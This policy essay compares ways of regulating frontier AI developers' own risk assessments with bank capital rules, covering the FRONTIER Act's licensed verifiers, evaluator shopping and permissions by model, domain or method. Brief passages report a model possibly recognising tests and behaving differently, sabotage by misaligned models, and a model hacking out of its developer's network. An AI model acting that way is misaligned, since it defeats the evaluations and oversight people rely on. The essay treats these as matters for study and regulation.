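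Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). He was harsher about an earlier White House framework for testing models, complaining in the Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* that the White House had overlooked what the framework was supposed to achieve. The complaint could apply to the new audits too, because they will not reassure outsiders much unless the companies say what result would count as a failure.

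Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-regulation altogether. He argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers can reduce the risks. Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If the report is right, it supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a company's internal governance matters as much as its models, and it is also a reason not to take that governance on trust.

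### When an honest assessment is wrong

Critics can object that a developer faces no consequence for an honest but mistaken assessment. Suppose that, six months after a developer's careful tests, outside researchers find a way to prompt the model that makes it far more helpful with biological weapons than the developer reported. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects the developer from a penalty. The developer must review its framework every year, but it decides whether to change anything, and the same team can assess the next model by the same method.

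Supporters can reply that if companies had to pay for honest errors, they would say less and perhaps test less. Experts also have no settled standard for deciding which of two assessments is right, so a regulator could easily punish the company with the better one. SB 1047, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and let the attorney general seek damages if they failed to. Even under that bill, a developer that had taken reasonable care and was still wrong would not have been liable.

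SB 53's good-faith exemption also doesn't stop injured people from suing under other laws. The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with state attorneys general was estimated to cost them $200–240 billion over 25 years. According to Duball, OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and nobody in the example has been harmed yet.

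The reply is convincing about fines but less so about revocation, because withdrawing a permission need not be a punishment. A bank supervisor can send a trading desk back to the formula by showing that its model performs badly, without having to show that the desk was dishonest. An AI regulator could likewise stop relying on a method that had failed while accepting that the developer had used it honestly. It would still need enough evidence to tell a bad method from bad luck, and an alternative for the developer to use. Published assessments and incident reports could eventually help with both, if they are detailed enough for outsiders to see which methods failed.

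## The case for taking the judgement away from the developer

Narrow permissions and disclosure laws both let a developer's conclusion about its own risks stand until someone shows it is wrong. Other people think that conclusion should not count at all, because the developer gains from a finding of safety. Some of them want fixed rules that apply however harmless a model seems. Others accept that someone must judge the risk, but want that person to work outside the company.

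### Fixed rules in banking

Thomas Hoenig, vice chairman of the US deposit insurer from 2012 to 2018, thought banks would game any capital requirement based on measured risk. He preferred a leverage ratio, which compares the owners' money with everything the bank holds, safe or risky.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets. It scales each asset by its estimated risk and must hold capital equal to 8% of the scaled total. If the bank's model puts that total at $25 billion, the bank needs $2 billion of capital. If the bank adjusts the model until the total is $20 billion, it needs $400 million less without selling any risky loans. A leverage ratio of 5% of total assets would require $5 billion in both cases.

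In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then a senior Bank of England official, and Vasileios Madouros argued that a complicated model has many numbers to estimate and, when data are scarce, tends to fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur. The Basel rulebook had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616. Yet among about 100 large banks, the simple leverage ratio at the end of 2006 predicted later failures better than the risk-based capital ratio did.

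One objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires the same capital for government bonds as for loans to shaky companies, so a bank can raise its expected profit by replacing the bonds with the loans. Fixed rules stop banks from adjusting their models, but banks can still look for risks that the rules ignore.

The Basel Committee took only part of the judgement away from banks. In March 2016 it proposed to stop them from modelling the risk of default on loans to other banks and very large companies, because such borrowers default too rarely for anyone to estimate the odds reliably. It also planned to end banks' own models of operational risk, such as fraud. The final rules of December 2017 let banks keep estimating how likely those borrowers were to default, but required them to use regulators' figures for how much a default would cost.

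In July 2023 American regulators proposed going further by ending the use of internal models for credit risk at large banks. Banks could still use internal models for trading, but each trading desk would need approval. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said it needed broad changes. Michelle Bowman took over Barr's job and the rewriting of the plan in June 2025.

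AI developers have far less experience of catastrophes than banks have of large companies defaulting, so Haldane's argument should apply more strongly to them. But a rule is hard to find, because regulators have no measure of AI's danger that is as easy to count as a bank's total assets. Computing power is the usual candidate, but Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

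A compulsory waiting period is one fixed rule a regulator could enforce. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve later ones (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests the law could require a wait for any model with significantly greater capabilities. But someone would have to decide which models those are, and nobody knows whether 14 days is far too short or unnecessary.

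### Regulatory markets

If some judgement is unavoidable, a government can give it to outsiders. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every developer must buy services from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government monitors their results and can take away their licences.

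Hadfield and Clark meant private regulation as an alternative both to detailed government rules, which go out of date quickly, and to self-regulation, which leaves developers accountable to nobody. Private regulators could also pay for technical staff whom a government agency might struggle to hire. The scheme suits a product like self-driving cars, because the government can count crashes. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because a private regulator could do poor work for years before anything went wrong.

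*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, gives two options for testing frontier models. One is regulatory markets, and the other is a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under either, the government could block or reverse a release.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles a regulatory market, though it leaves more of the final decision with the developer. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations to assess how developers manage catastrophic risk. An applicant would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find the applicant independent of the AI industry and the whole plan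 adequate.

Only a "very large" developer would need a licensed verifier. A developer would count as very large if it and its affiliates had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of such spending would instead be audited yearly on whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois.

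The licensed verifier must answer a harder question than the auditor. It must assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This applies to models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. Two verifiers could easily disagree, because one might expect much larger medical benefits from the same model or think a disaster much more likely.

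The developer must give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. It may impose reasonable security measures to protect trade secrets, but the verifier must describe any important limits on its access in its report.

The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days after receiving a report to tell the verifier how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its safety framework, the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

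Six months is a long time in AI development, so the verifier must send an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding of adequate protection no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or when the verifier's results need to be reproduced.

The bill does not make a developer wait for its verifier's approval before releasing a model. Its verification section sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access, missing deadlines or misleading the government, but none specifically for failing to make a recommended correction. Later regulations could specify when corrections are compulsory. If a catastrophe were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to restrict or stop using the model. In less urgent cases, a developer might disagree with its verifier,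 explain why, and carry on.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They proposed it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would override closely related state laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

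House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Democratic leaders want AI legislation, but the president may veto it.

### Proposals from developers and from Parliament

Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all now say that outsiders should test their companies' models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as a break from the industry's habit of reporting on itself.

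Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 framework that "self-assessment is not enough". Under the framework, each developer would still assess its models for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, but within six months of the law's enactment it would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating, for each kind of risk, whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusion. The public could then see, for example, that the evaluator accepted the biological assessment but not the cyber one, which a single overall verdict would hide.

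Anthropic offers several ways to block or deter dangerous releases but does not choose between them. An agency could act if the required reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a financial interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

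The ban on further releases resembles revocation, because a developer with a poor assessment would lose a freedom that other developers kept. But the ban would apply to all the developer's further covered models, even if the fault concerned only one risk, so a government might hesitate to use it.

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further than the June framework. It sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Developers would assess risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Stanton reports Amodei's argument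 that one careless company can endanger everyone, even if most companies are careful.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body would eventually write its own secret tests to make it harder for developers to tune their models to pass, but someone would still have to choose the pass mark.

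British MPs see the same weakness in voluntary testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent verification, of compulsory access to models and of a power to halt deployment. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain may find it hard to enforce a decision to block a model beyond its own market.

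### Shopping, capacity and information

A developer that chooses its verifier can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of three verifiers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the same inadequate safeguards. If the government assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong approval is 20%. If the developer can find out how all three would decide before hiring one, the chance that at least one will approve is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the verifier. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and funding but doesn't require random assignment.

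Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator would depend on pleasing one customer. These remedies seem well suited to the problem, but they only work if several good evaluators exist.

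There may not yet be enough independent evaluators to do this work. Anthropic concedes that the market for independent evaluation is not mature, and the FRONTIER Act allows for this by giving developers up to a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity is licensed. Even if the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed such a verifier the next day, developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. If no verifier qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The bill also asks Congress's audit office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. Anthropic's six-month deadline is shorter, but it probably means accepting evaluators before anyone has settled how to license them.

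A government agency could assess the risks itself, and Anthropic would ideally like an agency to be capable of this. But the agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, which is the problem that regulatory markets were supposed to solve.

Outside verifiers also depend on the developer for most of what they know. If a developer's staff never mention a worrying internal experiment, even a verifier with the right to request documents may not know to ask for the results. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the company with "roughly employee-like access", so that they can learn about problems from ordinary work and conversation. That should make problems harder to hide, but it won't help with dangers the developer hasn't noticed unless the evaluators run their own tests.

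### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that established companies are using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Sacks had already said in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

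Some supporters of regulation also distrust plans that come from the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both want stronger public control, unlike Sacks, who would leave safety to the companies.

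The danger to competitors depends on which companies the rules cover. The FRONTIER Act would not require a start-up to use a licensed verifier until it had spent $10 billion. Anthropic's own proposal would reach smaller rivals, because it covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. But it would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. The cost of an evaluator is unlikely to drive out many companies this large. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a compulsory slowdown, because it could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the slowdown began.

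Capture could also happen after a law passes. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the standards body's money. A strategy executive quoted by the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, expects a body like FINRA to adopt standards that suit its members, who tend to dominate the working groups. Another executive in the same report is more hopeful and cites the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, its operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They knew that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and AI developers may come to see their position the same way.

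If Anthropic would benefit from a rule, that is a good reason to let someone else write the details, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Leaving safety to developers, as Sacks prefers, would protect start-ups from some costs but would also leave the largest companies judging their own models.

### Relying on the verifier instead

A government that licenses verifiers has to decide how far to rely on them. A verifier's licence is itself a kind of revocable permission. The government agrees to give weight to the verifier's judgement, based on a plan it has approved, and can withdraw the licence if the work proves inadequate.

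A verifier usually has less to gain from a particular release than the developer does, so its judgement should be less biased. But the government still needs to know whether that judgement is sound. If it can't tell whether a developer has underestimated the risk of a biological attack, it will have much the same trouble assessing a verifier that reviewed the same tests and agreed. One of Anthropic's options would increase the government's reliance on outside judgement by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk.

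The threat of losing their licence would also have to be verifiers' main incentive to be careful. The FRONTIER Act protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the job without that protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but it means that a merely careless verifier has little to fear from the courts.

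Revoking a verifier's licence could be as awkward as sending a whole bank back to the standardised approach. Suppose three verifiers serve two developers each. If one loses its licence, the other two must each take on a third developer, a 50% increase in their work, or two developers will have no verifier. The government might well tolerate a weak verifier to avoid this. Separate licences for each risk domain would make revocation easier, as separate desk permissions do for banks, but the FRONTIER Act describes a single licence for the verifier's whole plan.

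## What a permission should cover: a model, a risk domain or a method

A regulator that wanted to rely on only some of an AI developer's judgements would have to decide how to divide them. It could give a separate permission for each AI model, each risk domain, or each assessment method, such as a capability test or a survey of experts. Trading desks offer a standard for comparing these three options.

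### What makes a trading desk a usable unit

Separate permissions for desks are practical because each desk has its own defined positions, head trader and daily results, and has the standardised approach to fall back on if it fails its tests. Under the Basel Committee's definition, each trading account belongs to only one desk, and the bank writes down which risks the desk may take, so it is clear where a loss belongs. A desk may have two head traders if their responsibilities are clear.

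Banks hold some foreign currency and commodities outside their trading business, and the Committee's rules treat these as if they sat on a "notional" desk. This desk needs no head or traders, but it must pass the numerical tests before the bank can get permission to model its risks.

### One model at a time

Developers keep changing their AI models, which makes it hard to define a permission by model, even though each model has a name, a release date and its own test results. Suppose that in January a regulator accepts a developer's assessments of a model. In March the developer trains the model further and gives it new software tools. In May a customer fine-tunes it, which means training it a little more for a special purpose. In July the developer releases a successor trained partly on the January model's answers. The regulator has to decide which of these the January permission covers.

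EU guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The March version would therefore count as the January model, however much it had improved. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests frontier models, quotes this rule but adds further checks. The developer runs quick tests on the model after each later stage of training and before giving it new tools, and repeats the full assessment if its capabilities change materially. Without conditions like these, a permission could soon cover a model that nobody had properly assessed.

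For a separate model like the July successor, a developer can use the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code by Samwald and colleagues. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, and the new one qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date quick tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
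- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The new model is then exempt from outside evaluation for that risk, and the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This seems to stop a developer from using each lightly assessed model as the reference for the next, a chain in which small increases in capability could add up. The Code is weaker when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. The developer has six months to find another reference or meet the full duties for every model that relied on it, and may have released several more by then.

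The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on licensed verifiers, sets out how far a restriction on one model extends to others. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a model, section 8(d)(3) extends the order to any model made by modifying the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), including by fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. The order also covers any model developed later that learns in substantial part from the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. The Secretary can make exceptions.

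In the example, an order against the January model would also cover the March version and the customer's fine-tuned version. It would cover the July successor only if the developer built that model after receiving the order, though the Secretary could add an existing successor by name.

A revocable permission could borrow from both rules by extending to a new model only after a comparison with the approved one, while a revocation would extend to the model's descendants unless the developer showed that they didn't share the fault. This would be stricter than applying the same rule to permissions and revocations, but a developer can often remove a safeguard much more easily than a dangerous capability.

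The same weights can carry different risks in different settings. The bill calls for a new assessment after a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. An emergency order can also restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access instead of the whole model. A permission might likewise cover a model when it is offered through a filtered website, but not when anyone can download it.

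Developers have moved away from assessing every model separately. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covers similar models together, and adds an analysis between reports if a model is significantly more capable. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. A permission could likewise cover any model below a certain level of capability. But models' overall capability is hard to compare when one is better at programming and another at biology.

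A model does less well than a desk on the other three properties. No single person at Anthropic answers for one model's risks, because the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report that covers all the company's models. A developer can keep a daily count of attempts to misuse each model, but the count is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A model sometimes has a ready substitute, because customers can go back to an older model that the regulator still accepts, but this helps less if the older model has the same fault.

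### One risk domain at a time

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already has separate sections for risk domains, including five pages on the risk that AI automates scientific research and speeds up the development of dangerous technologies.

Two METR reviews show that arguments about the same AI model can differ in quality from one domain to another. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without further work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did "not adequately support" that finding. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without outside evidence, such as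 METR's own tests and the model's record in public use.

A regulator that gave separate permissions for each risk domain could have relied on the sabotage assessment, perhaps with corrections, but not on the one about automated research.

Two reviews can't show how often this happens, or whether Anthropic is generally worse at assessing automated research. The sabotage assessment was a whole report and the automated research assessment was a short section, so the difference may reflect effort more than difficulty. METR also accepted both conclusions, so neither case shows a developer underestimating a risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic removed nothing, but a collection of reviews that developers can veto may leave out the harshest ones.

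A regulator that granted permission for a risk domain would still have to specify which models it covered. METR started the May review on March 6 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on April 27. The review applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

Dividing assessments by domain suits reviewers, who may have expertise in some risks but not others. METR did not review Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether automated AI research was a good early warning for those fields. Anthropic's policy lets different outside reviewers take different sections. The U.S. House bill would let the government form expert panels on particular risks to advise on verifiers' licences. A regulator could consult the same panels on a developer's permissions.

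Unlike a trading account, a danger can belong to more than one domain. If a model hacks out of its developer's network, that is both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The EU Code treats an AI that improves other AI systems without human help as a possible source of loss of control, while Anthropic assesses automated research separately. A regulator would need one list of domains and a rule for dangers that fit two of them. The simplest rule is probably to require the developer to have permission in both.

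A domain can have a responsible head, such as the company's chief biologist, but it lacks daily results for the same reason a model does. Default obligations are easier to imagine for a domain than for a whole company. A regulator could require strict biology filters after a poor biological assessment, or a waiting period after a poor assessment on automated research. Anthropic's policy recommends precautions for each domain, but they mostly consist of making a "strong argument" that the danger is contained. That can't be the default obligation for a developer whose arguments have just failed.

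### One method at a time

A regulator could also approve the assessment procedure and accept whatever result it gave. Bank supervisors do something similar when they approve the model that produces a trading desk's risk figures rather than each day's figures. The Basel Committee requires a bank to get approval before it changes a model significantly, and a supervisor can insist on a trial period first.

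Anthropic's work on automated research is an example of a problem that such approval might catch. The company's tests had mostly become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR points out that this could mean anything from 0% to 50%, so even if every respondent chose it, the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

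Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not contact those whose answers implied less risk. Four then changed to the lowest answer, and one never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but warned that such follow-ups could bias the results. It recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "below 1%". A regulator that had to approve the survey in advance could have asked for these changes before anyone answered it.

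Approval of a method would need an expiry rule. Suppose one year's model solves 60 of a test's 100 tasks and the next year's solves 97. A later model can solve only three more, however much more capable it is, and the test no longer supports a claim that the models lack the ability it measures. Anthropic was less confident in its August 2026 assessment of an unreleased model for this reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

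A saturated test could also mislead a developer that used it for the EU comparison. Two models scoring 99 would look similar even if one was far more capable, which is presumably why the Code calls for up-to-date tests and a safety margin.

Low scores can mislead too if the model recognises it is being tested and behaves differently. In its March review, METR saw a risk that this had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model acts against its developer's wishes. A permission might therefore end when any covered model scores above 90%, when there is good evidence that a model recognises the test, or after a year, whichever comes first. The test could still be valid for an older model that scores 60% and shows no sign of recognising it.

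Similarly, the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if technology has made its methods obsolete. A verifier might therefore lose its whole licence because of one outdated biology test. Approving each method separately would avoid this.

The main objection is that approval of new tests may come too slowly. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A developer that had to wait two months for approval of a new test might have only its old, saturated test in the meantime, or might keep using an approved test that its own staff no longer trusted.

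A method does fairly well on the four properties. A developer can define a test exactly, provided the permission also fixes how much time, computing power and software the tested model gets. The leader of the testing team can answer for it. The developer may use the same method on many models, so a record of its successes and failures should build up faster than one for any single model. If the method fails, another approved method or an outside evaluation could replace it, but only if one is available.

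### One failure under three schemes

An invented developer has two models, Large and Small. It assesses both for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, using either an expert survey or a set of test tasks. Experts in the survey judge that Large can't do a junior researcher's job. Two months later, outside testers give Large better tools and it does the job well. The table shows what the developer would lose if the regulator revoked one permission.

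| Assessment | Method used | Permission by model | Permission by domain | Permission by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, biological weapons | Survey | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Large, cyberattack | Test tasks | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Large, automated research | Survey | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Small, biological weapons | Survey | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Small, cyberattack | Test tasks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
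| Small, automated research | Test tasks | Kept | Lost | Kept |

The right choice depends on why the survey was wrong. If the experts spent too little time with Large, they may have misjudged its biological abilities too, so revoking by model makes sense. If nobody at the company understands how to judge automated research, revoking by domain is better, because the test tasks for Small may be no more reliable. If the survey was badly worded, there is reason to revoke by method, because the same wording may have distorted both biological assessments. The regulator may have to act before it knows which explanation is correct.

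It could also revoke permission only for the assessment that failed. That would disturb the developer least, but both biological assessments would still rest on a survey that had just gone wrong. A developer with ten models and four domains would also need 40 permissions, one for each combination of model and domain.

### Failures that spread

Suppose instead that a software fault disables a filter that both models use to block biological and cyber requests, which makes four of the six assessments wrong. Under domain permissions, the regulator can revoke exactly those four by withdrawing the biology and cyber permissions. Under model permissions, it has to revoke all six. Under method permissions, it may have nothing to revoke, because the fault is in neither the survey nor the test tasks. A regulator that approved methods would therefore need to approve the checks on safeguards as well as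 the tests of what models can do.

Anthropic had a broadly similar safeguard problem. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company revised an earlier chemical and biological rating after disclosing an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap could affect more than that rating, because Anthropic plans under its policy to use protections at least as strong for more advanced chemical and biological threats.

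Poor security can undermine even more. If a thief copies Large's weights and removes its safeguards, every assessment of Large that depended on those safeguards fails. Small may also be at risk, because it may be stored on the same network. Shared testing systems can also cause problems across units. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pauses in its internal cyber tests and some higher-risk training while it added monitoring.

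Shared staff pose a similar problem, because one team may run all six assessments. The Basel Committee expects a trader to work for one desk unless the bank can justify an exception, and forbids exceptions made only to help desks pass their tests. AI developers would find it harder to separate staff this way, because few people can assess these risks and the same engineers often maintain safeguards for several models.

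A more practical rule would require a record of what each assessment depends on. The Basel Committee already requires a bank's annual independent review to be detailed enough to show which trading desks any failing affects. An AI developer could list the filters, teams, computer networks and methods behind each assessment. In the example, the regulator could then look up the failed filter and find all four affected assessments. A serious failure of security or honesty would still need a company-wide response.

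### Evidence that would help choose

For now, a risk domain seems the best main unit for a permission, because outside experts and precautions already differ by domain. The permission should list the models it covers and give each method an expiry rule. Bank supervisors combine conditions for the bank, the trading desk and individual risk factors in much the same way, so regulators don't have to choose a single unit.

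Better evidence could change this. Reviewers could re-examine many assessments from several developers and record which ones understated the risk. Suppose 10% of all assessments did, but the rate was 50% among those that shared only a method with a faulty assessment and 15% among those that shared only a domain. Methods would then be a better unit for permissions than domains. If faults mostly recurred within a model and its descendants, the regulator should grant permissions by model family. To separate these explanations, some developers would have to use the same method in different domains, and different methods for the same model and domain.

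Regulators would also need to know how long a method stays useful. Approving methods could work well if a new test typically remains useful for two years and takes two months to approve. But if models saturate the test within three months, the approval would be out of date soon after the developer received it.

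## Whether developers would choose only the risks that suit them

A developer that can seek permission for each risk domain separately could seek it only in the domains that suit it. It might assess biological risk itself, because its tests there give reassuring results, but accept the default obligations for loss of control, because an honest assessment would require more than those obligations do. Banks face a similar choice between their own models and the regulator's formula, and European law has restricted that choice since at least 2006.

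### How accurate models can produce too little capital

Suppose a bank has four loan portfolios, and the standardised approach requires $100 million of capital for each. That approach is crude but right on average. The bank's own models are perfectly accurate.

| Portfolio | Formula | Bank's model | Bank's preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | $100 million | $70 million | $70 million |
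| Credit cards | $100 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Company loans | $100 million | $110 million | $100 million |
| Project finance | $100 million | $130 million | $100 million |
| Total | $400 million | $400 million | $360 million |

The bank needs $400 million to cover its risks, and it would hold that much if it used either approach for everything. If it models only home loans and credit cards, it holds 10% too little, even though no model understates any risk. This is because the formula requires too much for some portfolios and too little for others, and the bank has replaced it only where it required too much.

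Random errors in the models have the same effect. Suppose instead that the formula is right for every portfolio, and each model is equally likely to give $80 million or $120 million. The models are right on average, but the bank asks to use only those that give $80 million. On average, two of the four do, so the bank again holds an average of $360 million.

### Rules that made banks model everything

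To model the risk of a loan, a bank estimates how likely the borrower is to stop paying and, in some cases, how much the bank would then lose. Regulators calibrated this approach on the assumption that a bank would use it for nearly all its lending, according to the European Banking Authority's *Draft regulatory technical standards on the sequential implementation of the IRB Approach* (2014).

The EU's main law on bank capital, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), therefore required a bank that began modelling to extend its models to all its lending, apart from permitted exceptions (Article 148). The bank could do this in stages if the supervisor agreed, but the supervisor had to prevent it from using the delay selectively to hold less capital. Otherwise a bank could start with the portfolios where modelling would most reduce its capital requirement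 and take years over the rest.

Under the EBA draft, a bank's models would have to cover at least half of its relevant lending, measured both by amount and by risk, before a staged roll-out could begin. The bank would have to give a reason, such as missing data, for leaving a portfolio until later. The more a roll-out plan could understate risk, the faster the bank would have to complete it.

Article 150, headed *Conditions for permanent partial use* in the British version (2024), contained the permanent exceptions. For example, a bank could keep the formula for loans to governments if it had few large government borrowers and building a model would be unduly burdensome. It could also keep the formula for business too small and low in risk to matter. The EBA draft would have capped such business at 8% of relevant lending. It also discussed a 15% limit for cases where a supervisor had found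 that the formula did not require much less capital than a model would. The supervisor would estimate the model's requirement from evidence such as credit ratings or past losses.

A bank could also gain by switching between its model and the formula. If the model requires $80 million of capital in good years and $120 million in bad ones, while the formula always requires $100 million, a bank that can switch every year never has to hold more than $100 million. Article 149, *Conditions to revert to the use of less sophisticated approaches*, required the supervisor's permission to go back to the formula. The bank had to show that it wasn't switching to reduce the capital it had to hold, that the nature and complexity of its lending made the change necessary, and that its solvency and risk management would not suffer materially.

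### The 10% minimum for trading

The Basel Committee standard doesn't require a bank to use models for every trading desk, but at least 10% of the bank's capital requirement for trading risk must come from desks that qualify to use them. The bank checks this every quarter.

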